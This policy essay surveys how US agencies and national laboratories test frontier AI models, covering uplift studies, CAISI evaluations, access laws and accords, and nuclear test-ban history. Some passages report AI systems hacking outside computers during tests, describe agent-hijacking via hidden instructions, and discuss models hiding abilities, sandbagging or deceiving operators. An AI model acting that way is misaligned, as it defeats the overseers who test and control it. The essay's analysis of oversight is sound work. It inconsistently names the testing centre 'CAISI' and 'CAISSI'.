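In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI said Los Alamos's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead it. Los Alamos planned to measure how much GPT-4o, a model that could see and speak, helped experts carry out a safe procedure. The scientists changed both the model and the participants before the final study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They tested ten laboratory employees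 who had never done such work. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a text model trained to reason at length, and the other five had only the internet.

In the three-day task, participants had to get harmless laboratory bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. They could try twice, and the product was then checked with an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass.

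| Result | AI and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 3 | 2 |

The study was far too small to show an effect. If o1 had made no difference and five of the ten people were always going to succeed, a random split would have put at least three of those five in the AI group half the time. Even the wider gap on the first attempt would appear by chance about one time in four. The paper calls its results "consistent with" uplift, which is fair. An earlier summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), went further, saying the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

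The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, because most people without AI completed it. Experts gave brief help to anyone who was stuck, which contributed to some of the successes.

The scientists learned more from watching people work. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, though its long answers slowed people down. Such observations can suggest safeguards; for instance, a company might have its model refuse to give novices detailed instructions for certain machines. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should focus on how AI helps or fails people rather than on a single yes-or-no result. That is sensible for designing safeguards, but an official deciding whether to restrict a model still needs to know roughly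 how large the effect is.

The laboratory paid for the study from its own research fund and designed the experiment. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, so the study was partly independent of the company.

Speed is a bigger limitation, because such a study takes weeks to months. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody could run one for every new model. By the time they published, o1 was about a year old and OpenAI had released much stronger models. They propose running a few large studies to find exactly where AI makes the difference, then building quick tests of those points for later models.

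Quick tests become less useful over time, however. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. Evaluators would therefore have to keep writing harder tasks and occasionally repeat the laboratory study to check that high scores still indicate practical help. In November 2026, CAISSI published a draft on evaluation methods for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" (super intelligence) means AI.

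### How CAISSI draws on the laboratories

CAISI is the companies' main government contact for testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. Its staff also look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic says that American and British government testers found several weaknesses in its filters, before and after release, and that it used the findings to strengthen the filters.

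CAISI works with the national laboratories through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. The first members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises.

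This arrangement makes sense because no single agency has all the necessary people. CAISI knows how to run models and elicit their capabilities, while the laboratories know the hazards and bring other skills. For example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent the leader of its generative AI work and a psychologist, Jessica Baweja, who studies how people use AI. Baweja told PNNL (2024) that the taskforce lets experts evaluate models before deployment.

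It is unclear how many of the 40 evaluations the laboratories worked on. NIST says only that evaluators from across the government "may participate" and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A laboratory that comments on a finished test contributes much less than one that writes the questions and grades the answers.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

CAISSI can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISSI's report on it is dated 8 July. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISSI's own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't refuse the test, see the questions or change the model partway through.

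To compare models that have taken different sets of tests, CAISSI uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) gave it 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds, and would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

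The DeepSeek evaluation shows why a government would want its own tests. DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISSI, which had chosen its tests before seeing the results, estimated the gap at about eight months. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISSI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro may have seen some of the public problems in training, or PortBench may require different skills.

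GLM-5.2 did better, matching an American model released about six months earlier. The gap was even smaller in cyber skills. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software. On the full set of these tasks, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

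CAISSI could assess GLM-5.2 without help from American companies, but it needed their cooperation to measure how far the model trailed theirs. To compare abilities fairly, it used versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off, which the public can't get.

CAISI was also free to test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, but didn't. It notes that its safeguard results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they could remove its refusals.

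### A test written by a company

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI. The partners work under a cooperative research agreement signed in 2025 rather than an ordinary purchase contract. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry for the test, and experts selected the 600 questions. The questions are about work that has both legitimate and harmful uses, so you can't tell from a question what the person asking it intends.

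Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' risk assessments often differed from those of experts, and the models answered most of the questions they had themselves identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

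These are Scale's own figures, and they are better evidence about the models' judgement than about their danger. A score of 67% doesn't show how much a model would help a novice, because a novice with a search engine might score 20% or 60%. The finding that models answer questions they identify as risky is more useful, since a company can act on it directly.

Letting a company write the test has advantages. Scale's staff write such questions all the time, and its policy chief, Max Fenkell, says it could do the same in any field the government cares about. But Scale also works for the private sector, so CAISI should find out which AI developers are its customers. Government chemists could reduce the risk of bias by checking a sample of the questions and grading some of the answers.

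Scale keeps the questions private because models do better on tests that have appeared in their training text. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has adopted a similar approach in a programme announced in July 2026, which will use exclusive data to grade models. By contrast, Taylor (2026), a company chief executive credited with establishing CAISSI, calls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for safety tests that are public and that people can interpret. He argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do. His call for public tests also has merit, because outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they never see. CAISSI could keep its current questions private and publish them once they are replaced.

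### What tests cost in computing

CAISI's published token budgets make it possible to estimate the cost of a typical test. CAISI allows a model up to a million tokens for each of 285 hacking challenges. Text that the model reads counts only partly toward this limit, so the true number of tokens can be several times higher. For the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, the full budget comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro's output, that many tokens would cost about $1,000.

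Harder questions take more computing to answer. If a model sabotages its work in one of every 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also want to test the model in many situations, because it might misbehave in only a few.

| Work on a model with 100 billion weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
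| 285 hacking challenges, once each | 285 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/100,000 |
| Further training on 100 million tokens, for elicitation | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/100,000 |
| One situation, 3,000 runs | 3 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1/10,000 |
| 100 situations, 3,000 runs each | 300 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1/100 |

The table assumes a million tokens per run. The largest job in it would take the Frontier supercomputer about three and a half hours at one-third utilisation, or a day and a half at a tenth of that utilisation. The same job would cost about $1 million at DeepSeek's price, and more with the most capable American models.

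Further training needs few operations but a lot of memory. A trillion-weight model that runs on one node of Oak Ridge's Lux machine would need at least seven nodes to train all of its weights. Extra computers don't shorten long tasks. If an agent needs four days to finish a job, they let testers run more copies at once, but each copy still takes four days. This matters when a company gives the government only a week or two for testing before release.

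CAISI tested both Chinese models on cloud servers with the same kinds of NVIDIA chips that companies rent. The laboratories' supercomputers are therefore useful to it mainly when a test involves secrets or needs a machine cut off from the internet.

### The missing tests for loss of control

According to Taylor, it emerged in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside computers during tests. Officials therefore have reason to ask whether a model might deceive its operators, sabotage their work or escape their control, but published government work hardly addresses these questions.

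CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro contain no tests for deception or sabotage. NIST's description of the TRAINS taskforce lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, "and more", but doesn't mention loss of control. The taskforce may still cover it, and some of CAISI's 40 evaluations may have tested for it. The NNSA, Los Alamos and DualChem projects all concern misuse by people.

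CAISSI comes closest to testing for loss of control with its tests of agent hijacking. The testers hide hostile instructions in an email, document or calendar entry and see whether an AI agent obeys them. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks, but some of the attacks that CAISSI developed for it succeeded. These tests only cover cases where an outsider takes control of the agent, so a model could resist every attack and still mislead its own operator.

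Two weapons laboratories test AI systems for the energy industry. Sandia observes how they perform under cyberattack in simulated power networks, and Livermore's Mjölnir testbed subjects them to hostile inputs, according to ExecutiveGov. Both check whether a product is secure and reliable. Sandia's simulated networks could also be a good place to see what a frontier agent does when it controls equipment and believes nobody is watching, but that would be a new project.

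Leaving out deception also weakens the misuse tests, because a model that recognised a test could deliberately give poor answers. To rule this out, testers need more than a chat window:

| What testers want to know | Access they would need |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is hiding an ability | The weights, or a way to train the model further and see whether its score jumps |
| Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test | The weights, to study its internal calculations, and the full text of its reasoning |
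| Whether training rewarded deception or included the test questions | Training data, scoring rules and saved copies from earlier stages |
| Whether it misbehaves in real work | Logs of how the company's own staff use it, with what tools and permissions |

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and sometimes give it access to their own code and computers. A test shortly before release comes too late to catch harm from that use. Logs of the internal use could also show behaviour that no tester thought to look for.

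For open-weight models, the government already has the most important item in the table, the weights. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and could have studied the model's internal calculations or trained it further without anyone's permission. Lack of access can't explain why its report contains no such work. CAISI's instructions, which stress national security and competition with China, may have left little room for it, or its staff may have considered the methods too immature. A national laboratory could start developing the methods now on an open-weight model. To use them on Claude or GPT, it would need material that only Anthropic or OpenAI can provide.

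## The government's power to obtain models for testing

Even a skilled government tester can examine a closed model only on terms that the company accepts. Suppose a company lends a national laboratory a new model for five days. It supplies a version from two months before the planned release, leaves its filters on and forbids the laboratory to publish. The testers could do excellent work and still describe a version that is never released. If they noticed something odd on the fourth day, they would have almost no time to investigate.

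### From a public account to a legal duty

The government can obtain a closed model in four main ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Route | What testers can get | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model, with its filters | Almost everything, including whether to close the testers' account |
| Voluntary agreement | An unreleased model, often with reduced safeguards | Whether to take part, which version to supply and for how long |
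| Condition of a contract | Whatever the contract specifies for the product that an agency buys | Whether to sell on those terms |
| Statutory duty | Whatever the law lists, which could include weights and training records | How promptly it complies, and whether to fight the demand in court |

The government cannot run its most secret tests through a public account, because the company could read the questions. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, therefore relies on voluntary agreements. Its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover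 some of those developers.

A contract gives the government more leverage, since it can refuse to pay. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to use contract clauses or other means to stop any company from disabling, degrading or secretly changing an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also requires them to test the systems they adopt. These provisions mainly concern keeping a purchased product running. An agency could add a right to inspect training records, but the company could decline to sell, and the right might not cover a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

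Access through contracts is also fragile, because an unrelated dispute can end it. NSPM-11 requires agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which could cut off testers as well as other users. But it allows exceptions of up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the possible grounds. Such an exception would have been useful in early 2026, when President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology put NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude in doubt.

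### The 2024 memorandum and what replaced it

The Energy Department's most detailed instructions on testing frontier models came from Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made CAISSI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. It would lead the unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks and of "system autonomy", but nuclear and radiological risks went to the Energy Department. The department had four deadlines in 2025:

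- By 21 February, NNSA was to seek to develop the capability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, with computers that could handle nuclear secrets, automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers.
- By 22 April, it was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Testers were to examine the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more ability.
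- By 22 May, the department was to help draw up a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risks.
- By 21 July, it was to start a pilot project for those tests and send the president its first yearly assessment of the nuclear results, including whether anyone needed to take corrective action.

The memorandum also asked NNSA for the technical and legal tools to move a company's model quickly and securely into a government facility, which may have mattered more. Without them, legal and security reviews could use up most of the time available for a test. But no company had to send a model. The 30-day deadline began when NNSA received one, so it bound the government's testers but did not entitle them to a developer's model.

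NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began six months before the memorandum, shows that some of this capability existed. It is unclear whether the department met the four deadlines or whether the president received an assessment.

NSPM-11 rescinded the earlier memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies this by calling the earlier memorandum outdated and objecting to its "ideological mandates". Under NSPM-11, the Energy Department helps plan secure computing for national security agencies, including a "test range" for AI. It also works with willing companies to protect their technology, possibly through joint red-teaming, and applies AI to national security through the Genesis Mission.

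The instruction to test companies' models for nuclear risks is missing from the public text. It could be in a classified annex, which was due by early September. NNSA may also continue testing without an instruction, because NSPM-11 leaves each agency's legal authority intact. But the department no longer has a publicly stated deadline for evaluating a new model, or a publicly stated duty to report its findings to the president.

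### Executive Order 14409

Three days before he signed NSPM-11, President Trump had signed an order on access to unreleased models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can, had alarmed officials, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

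1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. They also settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
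4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, so testers may be unable to publish their results.

The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the change from 90 days a "game changer" because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He also wrote that the process applies only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber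 ability. If officials apply it that way, a company could make a large change through a series of small updates, none of which would qualify.

Thirty days is enough for a standard set of tests. CAISSI had no early access to GLM-5.2, and its report is dated only 22 days after the model's release. But thirty days is a short time to investigate an unexpected result, such as a sign that a model was hiding an ability.

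The order covers only cyber abilities, not nuclear or biological weapons, and it would cover loss of control only as far as a cyber test happened to reveal it. The order doesn't name the Energy Department. The three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary through NIST, and coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". They could use that phrase to bring in the national laboratories, for instance to test whether a model can attack one of Sandia's simulated power networks, but the laboratories have no right to take part.

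### A secret framework and a voluntary one

The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August 2026 but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore learn of a review only if someone involved chooses to disclose it, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did when he said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

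On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a process giving the government priority access to frontier models must be public. The president had still not released the framework by 13 October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters because British government testers also examine American models before release.

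There is a good reason to classify the tests themselves: an adversary who knew them could work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's audit office. These omissions are harder to defend, since an adversary would learn very little from the number of models tested and the number that crossed the threshold.

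The Congressional Research Service sees three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. So far the first seems the least urgent, because the administration can put pressure on developers that refuse. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and Conner calls the new system "de facto" licensing.

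Pressure of this kind may well get testers a model. It is less likely to get them the training data, saved copies and internal logs they would need to look for deception, because no rule specifies what the company must provide. Such pressure also depends on whether the president wants the test.

### Outside assessors for the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that without outside technical experts, nobody can catch the NSA's errors.

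The order's wording is less clear than this. Three agencies build the tests together, and the director then makes "such a determination", which grammatically refers to choosing the threshold. The order doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The NSA will probably do both, but the objection holds either way, because the agency also has its own interests. Part of its job is to break into foreign computers, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous.

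Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. Her four candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security center run by MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

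She accepts that an extra assessor would require time and money, but considers this manageable because these centers already have defence contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings. That is plausible for money, but time is tighter, since a second team would have to share the 30 days with the first unless it worked alongside the NSA from the start. The assessors could save time by checking the tests and the threshold before any company submits a model, and then reviewing only disputed or borderline results.

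None of Liu's four candidates is a national laboratory, although nearly all the national laboratories have the same legal status. Her candidates already work with the agencies that run the process, which is a practical advantage but also makes them less independent of the NSA. A laboratory such as Sandia or Livermore answers to a different department and would have less to lose by telling the NSA that its threshold was wrong, but it would first need a new agreement between departments.

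### A bill that would oblige developers to cooperate

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would give the Energy Department the power to obtain models for testing, which all these arrangements lack. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, which would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it.

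The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the secretary needed for it on request, which might include:

- the system's code and weights;
- the data used to train it;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its design and training.

This would give testers most of what they need to investigate deception. The list does not include logs of how a company uses a model internally, but it only gives examples. The duty also appears to begin before release, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. Officials could therefore ask about a model while the company was still building it or using it only on its own computers.

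Anyone who released a covered system without meeting these duties would break the law. The fine for that, or for refusing to cooperate, would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could afford the minimum, but the bill sets no maximum.

To avoid the ban, a developer has to cooperate with the programme, but its model doesn't have to pass any test. The bill sets no safety standard and no deadline for finishing the tests, so a company that had handed over everything could release a model before the results arrived, or even if they were alarming. The secretary would report the risks to the company and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Congress would then decide what to do with the evidence.

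Much of the programme would concern loss of control. The secretary would collect data on how likely each system is to deceive its operators, hide its abilities or resist being shut down. The government's published tests hardly cover these subjects. Some of the terms are defined too loosely to measure. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot writing 120 words when asked for 100. The programme would also have to study harm to labour markets, which nuclear laboratories have no special knowledge of.

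A developer could also build a very capable model that stayed below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a conventional model with a trillion weights crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total but only 50 billion active weights would need about 330 trillion. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold would probably lag behind the technology.

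The bill also authorises no money and doesn't mention the national laboratories, although the department would have few other places to run such tests. It sets no rules for guarding the weights the department would collect. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the more limited information gathered under Executive Order 14409 could attract attackers. A government store of every leading company's weights would be a far more valuable target. Companies would have good reason to ask who could copy their weights and when the government would delete them.

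The Senate referred S. 2938 to its commerce committee. The bill had not become law by February 2026, the date of the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). In July the Congressional Research Service still described compulsory testing before release as an option for Congress. It is unclear whether the committee has acted on the bill since. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

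### Energy, Commerce or the NSA

The bill gives no reason for choosing the Energy Department, but one can make a good case for it. The department's weapons laboratories have long experience of protecting information that other countries want. A tester at Livermore could receive the weights, run the model on a disconnected machine and check its answers against real weapons data. CAISI would have to borrow most of that expertise, equipment and data.

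CAISSI is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could soften CAISSI's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

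The case for Commerce is CAISI's experience and its working relationships with the companies. Starting again in another department would waste some of both. S. 2938 doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA has the best claim to lead on cyberattacks, but an intelligence agency is a poor choice to produce findings the public should see.

Moving the work to the Energy Department would not remove political pressure, because the president can also fire the energy secretary. The department would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be demanding model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while courting them as partners in Genesis. Congress could reduce this conflict by keeping the testing programme's budget and management separate from Genesis.

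An older proposal, the TEST AI Act, called for NIST and the Energy Department to cooperate on testbeds for AI systems. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, introduced it in 2023. The division of labour made sense, since NIST would provide expertise in measurement and the laboratories would provide computers and secure facilities, but the bill did not oblige companies to submit their models. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and it is unclear whether any successor has made progress.

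A workable law could combine the two approaches. Something like S. 2938 would require companies to hand over their models, the laboratories would hold the weights and run the classified tests, and CAISSI would design the general tests. The requirement matters most, because without it a company could refuse access no matter which department did the testing.

### The White House accord and its auditors

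The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. The accord carries no penalties, and the companies need not publish their auditors' findings (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

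Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor its models' safety, and announce how it will stop the models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

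The accord has already helped give outsiders more access to one company than Executive Order 14409 requires. OpenAI has signed agreements with four private organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. Depending on the task, they can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

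Testing for loss of control requires this kind of access, and private assessors got it without a statute. However, OpenAI chose the four assessors and set the terms. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or use none at all. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. The government also has no evident right to see the full results, so officials might learn only what OpenAI and its assessors decide to publish.

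No national laboratory is among OpenAI's four assessors, and the milestones announced in December give government laboratories no role. Bidding for ordinary auditing work would be awkward for a laboratory because federal rules limit its ability to compete with private firms. Testing for nuclear risk is different because it requires weapons secrets. A company could ask NNSA to do that part of the audit, but none of the announced milestones requires it to.

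## How laboratory advice shaped decisions on nuclear testing

Even with full access to a company's model, government testers would achieve little if officials ignored their findings. The best-documented precedent for officials weighing this kind of technical advice is the dispute over whether the United States should stop testing nuclear weapons. From the 1950s to the 1990s, presidents asked the scientists who designed the country's warheads whether tests were necessary. These scientists knew the weapons better than anyone else in the government, but their laboratories depended on testing.

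### Whether the Soviet Union could cheat

President Eisenhower was interested in halting tests, but his advisers disagreed, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Lewis Strauss, whose Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons laboratories, thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought a pause would improve the country's image.

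In June 1957 Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, the physicists behind the Livermore laboratory, told Eisenhower about "clean" bombs that would produce very little fallout. Eisenhower soon predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" at a news conference. Dulles, who had heard the same appeal, remained sceptical. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to a history of these scientists, he wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban.

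Teller also argued that the United States could not be sure of detecting Soviet cheating if the tests were small or underground, as Time's *The Atom* reported. A conference of experts in Geneva studied that question in 1958 and concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, together with on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Because of this finding, Eisenhower called for formal negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*.

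Then a new theory cast doubt on the finding. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush anything, and the rock springs back. Berkner writes in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that the strength of the wave in this case is proportional to its frequency and to the energy of the explosion. The low-frequency waves, which travel farthest, are therefore weak. Once the cavity is large enough for this, making it larger gives no further advantage.

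If a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, a 50-kiloton explosion would look like a 5-kiloton one, and a 5-kiloton explosion would fall below the range that the Geneva experts had promised to identify.

James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, wanted to find out by experiment how strongly underground tests could be muffled and to make the data available to both sides. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, he wrote that if the muffling proved very strong, the United States might have to change or drop its plan to police underground tests.

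The weapons scientists had a stake in the decision on testing. Livermore, which Teller directed by then, cut its testing staff from 350 to about 150 during the moratorium. But Eisenhower's advisers also heard from scientists outside the laboratories. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* lists both Teller and Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, as members of a panel on resuming tests. The members took part as individuals, and officials treated their report as one input among others.

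Eisenhower left office in 1961 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that year. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where detection was hardest. Teller's side was right that muffling works, as an American experiment in a salt cavity showed in 1966. An adviser's self-interest justified checking the claim, as Killian proposed, but not dismissing it.

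### The laboratory directors and President Carter

President Carter at first wanted a test ban with no end date. According to Leonard (2017), the main obstacle in 1977 was the Soviet Union's demand to exempt "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which American officials feared would hide weapons tests. The argument in Washington then shifted from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether its own warheads would stay reliable, as Kincade observed at the time in *Banning nuclear tests*.

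Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, said they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. At a White House meeting on 2 May 1978, General David Jones cited their opinion as one of two reasons why the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a test ban. But he acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on a permanent ban, whereas the meeting was about one lasting a few years. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting records that the White House staff agreed to ask the directors again.

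On 20 May Carter decided to seek a five-year ban, which the Federation of American Scientists welcomed. He ruled out tests in the kiloton range, although the Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs had argued that tests of 3 to 5 kilotons would be enough to solve reliability problems. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger then pressed for a shorter ban. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Schlesinger argued in June that if Carter would not permit kiloton tests, the choice between three and five years would matter most for keeping the laboratories' skills.

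By July officials were considering a three-year halt to testing. *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger* (1978) forwarded new comments from the two laboratory directors and summarised the case. Schlesinger expected limited harm to safety and reliability, and called the chance of a defect in an important weapon "low". He wrote more about the laboratories' staff, warning that good designers would be hard to keep even for three years unless the government showed that it was determined to resume testing and paid for the preparations.

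This concern was legitimate, because a country that might need to fix a warhead needs people who can do it. It was also about the laboratories' own future, and a president who heard only that the directors lacked "adequate confidence" could easily have missed how much of their case depended on that concern. The Federation of American Scientists disputed the premise that the government had to keep the weapons laboratories open indefinitely.

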